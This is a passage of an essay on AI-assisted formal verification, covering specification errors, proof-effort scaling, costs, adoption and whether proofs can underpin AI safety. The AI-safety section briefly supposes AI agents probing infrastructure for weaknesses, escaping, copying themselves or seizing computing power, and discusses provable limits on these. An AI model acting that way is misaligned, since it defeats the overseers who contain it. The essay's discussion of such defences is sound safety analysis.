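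The bugs found in Lean's kernel in summer 2026 weaken this premise only slightly, since independent checkers rarely share a bug. Keles raises a more serious problem by asking who will review the rest of the trusted computing base. People assumed that the developers of seL4 and CompCert had not proved something trivial, because the work was slow and the developers' reputations depended on it. Other researchers then reviewed these systems and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, and not all of it can be reviewed as closely.

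So the author's reliability still matters, because a correct proof doesn't show that the theorem states the right property. Bug reports don't have this problem, because anyone can run the input and see what happens. Keles would like people to name the properties they have proved instead of speaking of "formally verified software". Proofs about compiled code leave reviewers less to check, because one model of the processor replaces a separate model of every programming language. Reviewers must still check that model and the model of Linux.

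### Who checks the specification?

Kleppmann expected writing specifications to become the main challenge, but considered this progress because it is far quicker than writing proofs by hand. AI could help by translating between ordinary and formal language. Kleppmann thought the risk of losing some subtleties in translation was manageable.

Tolmach and Klaus are more concerned, and give the example of a queue that several threads use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody must decide whether items have to come out in the order they went in, whether the program can run out of memory, and which operations other threads can interrupt. If those choices are wrong, even a valid proof establishes the wrong property.

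An AI-written specification can go wrong when the formal model doesn't match the program. Researchers asked Claude to model etcd's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

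A model of another system, ZooKeeper, stored votes in a set. If a server votes for A and then changes its vote to B, the real program overwrites the first vote, but the model keeps both. A valid proof about the model could therefore fail to hold for elections in ZooKeeper.

Running the program can expose such a mismatch. In trace validation, a tool records what the real program does and checks whether the model allows it. Here the recording would show one vote where the model requires two. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) covers the technique in its account of using AI to model two widely used Raft libraries. Trace validation is a form of testing, so it can miss differences that don't appear in the recorded runs. The xv6 project and Anthropic's project avoided the mismatch problem by working directly on the compiled code.

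The other danger is a theorem that doesn't express what people meant. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a benchmark that includes deliberately false statements. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 9 × 5 = 45, but the benchmark gave the answer as 51. An AI translator turned this into a theorem about natural numbers:

- For every natural number x, if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51.

The theorem is vacuously true because no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. The translator made a false claim provable by choosing natural numbers.

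Such errors are common. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5 per cent of the Lean statements an agent produced compiled, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. In a study of Verus specifications, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Review by a second model therefore helps, but can't replace a person who knows what the program is for.

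That person's job is harder for some kinds of software than others. A compression library has a published format to follow, and a compiler has two language definitions. Most programs have no such specification, an objection Mike Dodds raised in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* in 2025. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a simple interface and a clear job, and a user interface to the seat, for which there is no formula.

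Critical software can also be written in a language that lacks a precise definition. COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still use, exists in many versions with their own extensions. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, researchers in the 1990s tried to define its meaning formally but covered only 40 per cent of the language.

### Larger programs, and who would use the result

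Even if every premise held, cheaper proof might not reach the largest programs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* applies the square rule for proof effort, taking seL4 as 10,000 lines and 20 person-years. If AI makes the work s times faster, verifying n lines takes

20 × (n / 10,000)² / s person-years.

The article takes 7,500 person-years as the most effort anyone would put in, based on a 2008 estimate of the work that had gone into Linux. Within that limit, a project could verify about 190,000 lines without AI, 610,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold one. A hundredfold speed-up thus allows only ten times as much code. Linux now has about 40 million lines, so verifying it within the same limit would require a speed-up of more than 40,000 times.

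Nobody knows whether the square rule holds for agents. Anthropic's project covered many libraries with separate proofs, and xv6 is smaller than seL4, so neither tested how effort grows within one large program.

Someone also has to pay for verification, and Kleppmann points out that users bear much of the cost of bugs, while developers would bear the cost of proof. Suppose a proof would prevent bugs in a free library that would cost its maintainers $5,000 and its users $500,000. At $1 million, the proof is not worth buying. At $100,000, it would benefit the users as a group, but the maintainers would lose money by paying for it, and each user would prefer that someone else paid. The maintainers would gain from paying for it themselves only if it cost less than $5,000. If it costs more than that but less than the $505,000 it would save, it needs a sponsor, as the open-source libraries had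 in Anthropic.

Once a program is verified, people may still not use it. miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, took ten years to develop but is used much less than the unverified OpenSSL. The two have different interfaces, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch. Proving facts about software that people already run, as was done with the open-source libraries, avoids this problem and so has an advantage over writing verified replacements. Kleppmann, too, expected habits to become the limiting factor once the technology worked.

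### Precedents for AI safety

Researchers who want mathematical guarantees about AI can cite seL4 and CompCert as evidence that proof works for real systems, but how well the precedent applies depends on what they want to prove.

Verification is best suited to the ordinary software that AI systems run on. Keystone, an ARIA-funded project described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, aims to verify software that serves language models to many customers at once. Two customers' queries may share a processor, so a fault in the software that separates them could expose one customer's data to the other. seL4 also separates programs that share hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends verifying such infrastructure partly because AI agents might look for weaknesses in it. It concedes that proof can't remove every risk, but argues that securing the parts people can define formally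 would leave an agent fewer ways to escape.

Other proposals are more ambitious. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called for designing AI systems so that their safety can be formally verified. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed proving that AI systems meet a formal safety specification. Dalrymple also noted in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* that the leading AI companies were pursuing safety approaches that lack proof-like guarantees.

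Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that these proposals go far beyond what engineers do today. Structural engineers use models to estimate the forces on a bridge and how much it can bear, but they don't try to prove that nothing harmful will happen. CompCert's theorem could be exact because the source program and the machine code both have defined meanings, but there is no comparable specification for harm in the physical world. A proof that a robot never injures anyone would need a definition of injury and a model of everything the robot might touch, including people.

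Omohundro replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people should design systems whose safety they can prove, instead of trying to prove things about whatever they have already built. The developers of Yxv6 designed their file system this way. The reply is convincing for software, but a designer can't simplify the world in which the software acts.

Omohundro also argued that a proof can cover a physical system without simulating every possible future. His example was a weight on a spring, modelled by the equation m × acceleration = −kx, where x is the distance from rest. This equation implies that the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes. Since the first term cannot be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight moves. The reasoning is sound, but it only proves something about the equation. A real spring can wear out or stretch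 too far for the equation to hold, so somebody must still show by measurement that the model fits.

A narrower proposal avoids much of the dispute by protecting the hardware that AI runs on. Omohundro suggested that provable protections could limit how much computing power an AI system gets and whether it can copy itself. In a keynote at PLDI (2026), a conference on programming languages, Gagandeep Singh described building agents that provably obey formally specified constraints. "Never send this file outside the company" might be such a constraint, if the proof covers every route by which a file could leave, but "Never cause harm" does not yet have a formal specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* now combines long-term work on theory with near-term funding for teams that apply current tools to real problems.

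### What surveys and forecasts can establish

*The expert survey on formal methods* (Garavel, 2020) asked 130 specialists, including three Turing Award winners, 30 questions about their field. The respondents were a large share of a small profession, but they answered before language models could write proofs about systems software. They had also chosen careers in formal methods, so the survey is better evidence of what specialists think than of whether other engineers will adopt their tools.

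Surveys with a wider scope tend to get fewer ratings per topic. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 people to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research from 1 to 5, for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy. They encouraged people to rate only areas they knew. If each person had rated 20 areas, each area would have received about ten ratings. With a typical spread of one point between experts, the average of ten ratings is uncertain by about 0.7 points in either direction, which is enough to reorder much of a ranking. People who know an area also tend to believe in it, which may inflate its ratings.

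*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gave a speed-up of three to ten times as the most plausible outcome over the next few years. That forecast was probably too cautious, since the xv6 project suggests a speed-up of 20 times or more, although its comparison with seL4 is rough. Kleppmann imagined the whole process becoming automatic within a few years, but in 2026 the xv6 project still needed close supervision from two experts.

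Kleppmann also predicted that verification would "go mainstream", and in November 2026 Keles judged that it had, citing new companies and the interest of people who build leading coding tools. But neither set a threshold, and interest is weaker evidence than verified software in use. A forecast that "the Linux kernel will be verified by 2030" also lacks a threshold. One reader might accept a proof that one driver never crashes, while another would expect functional correctness for all 40 million lines. To be testable, the forecast would have to state the kernel version, the property to be proved, the assumptions and who must have reviewed the specification.
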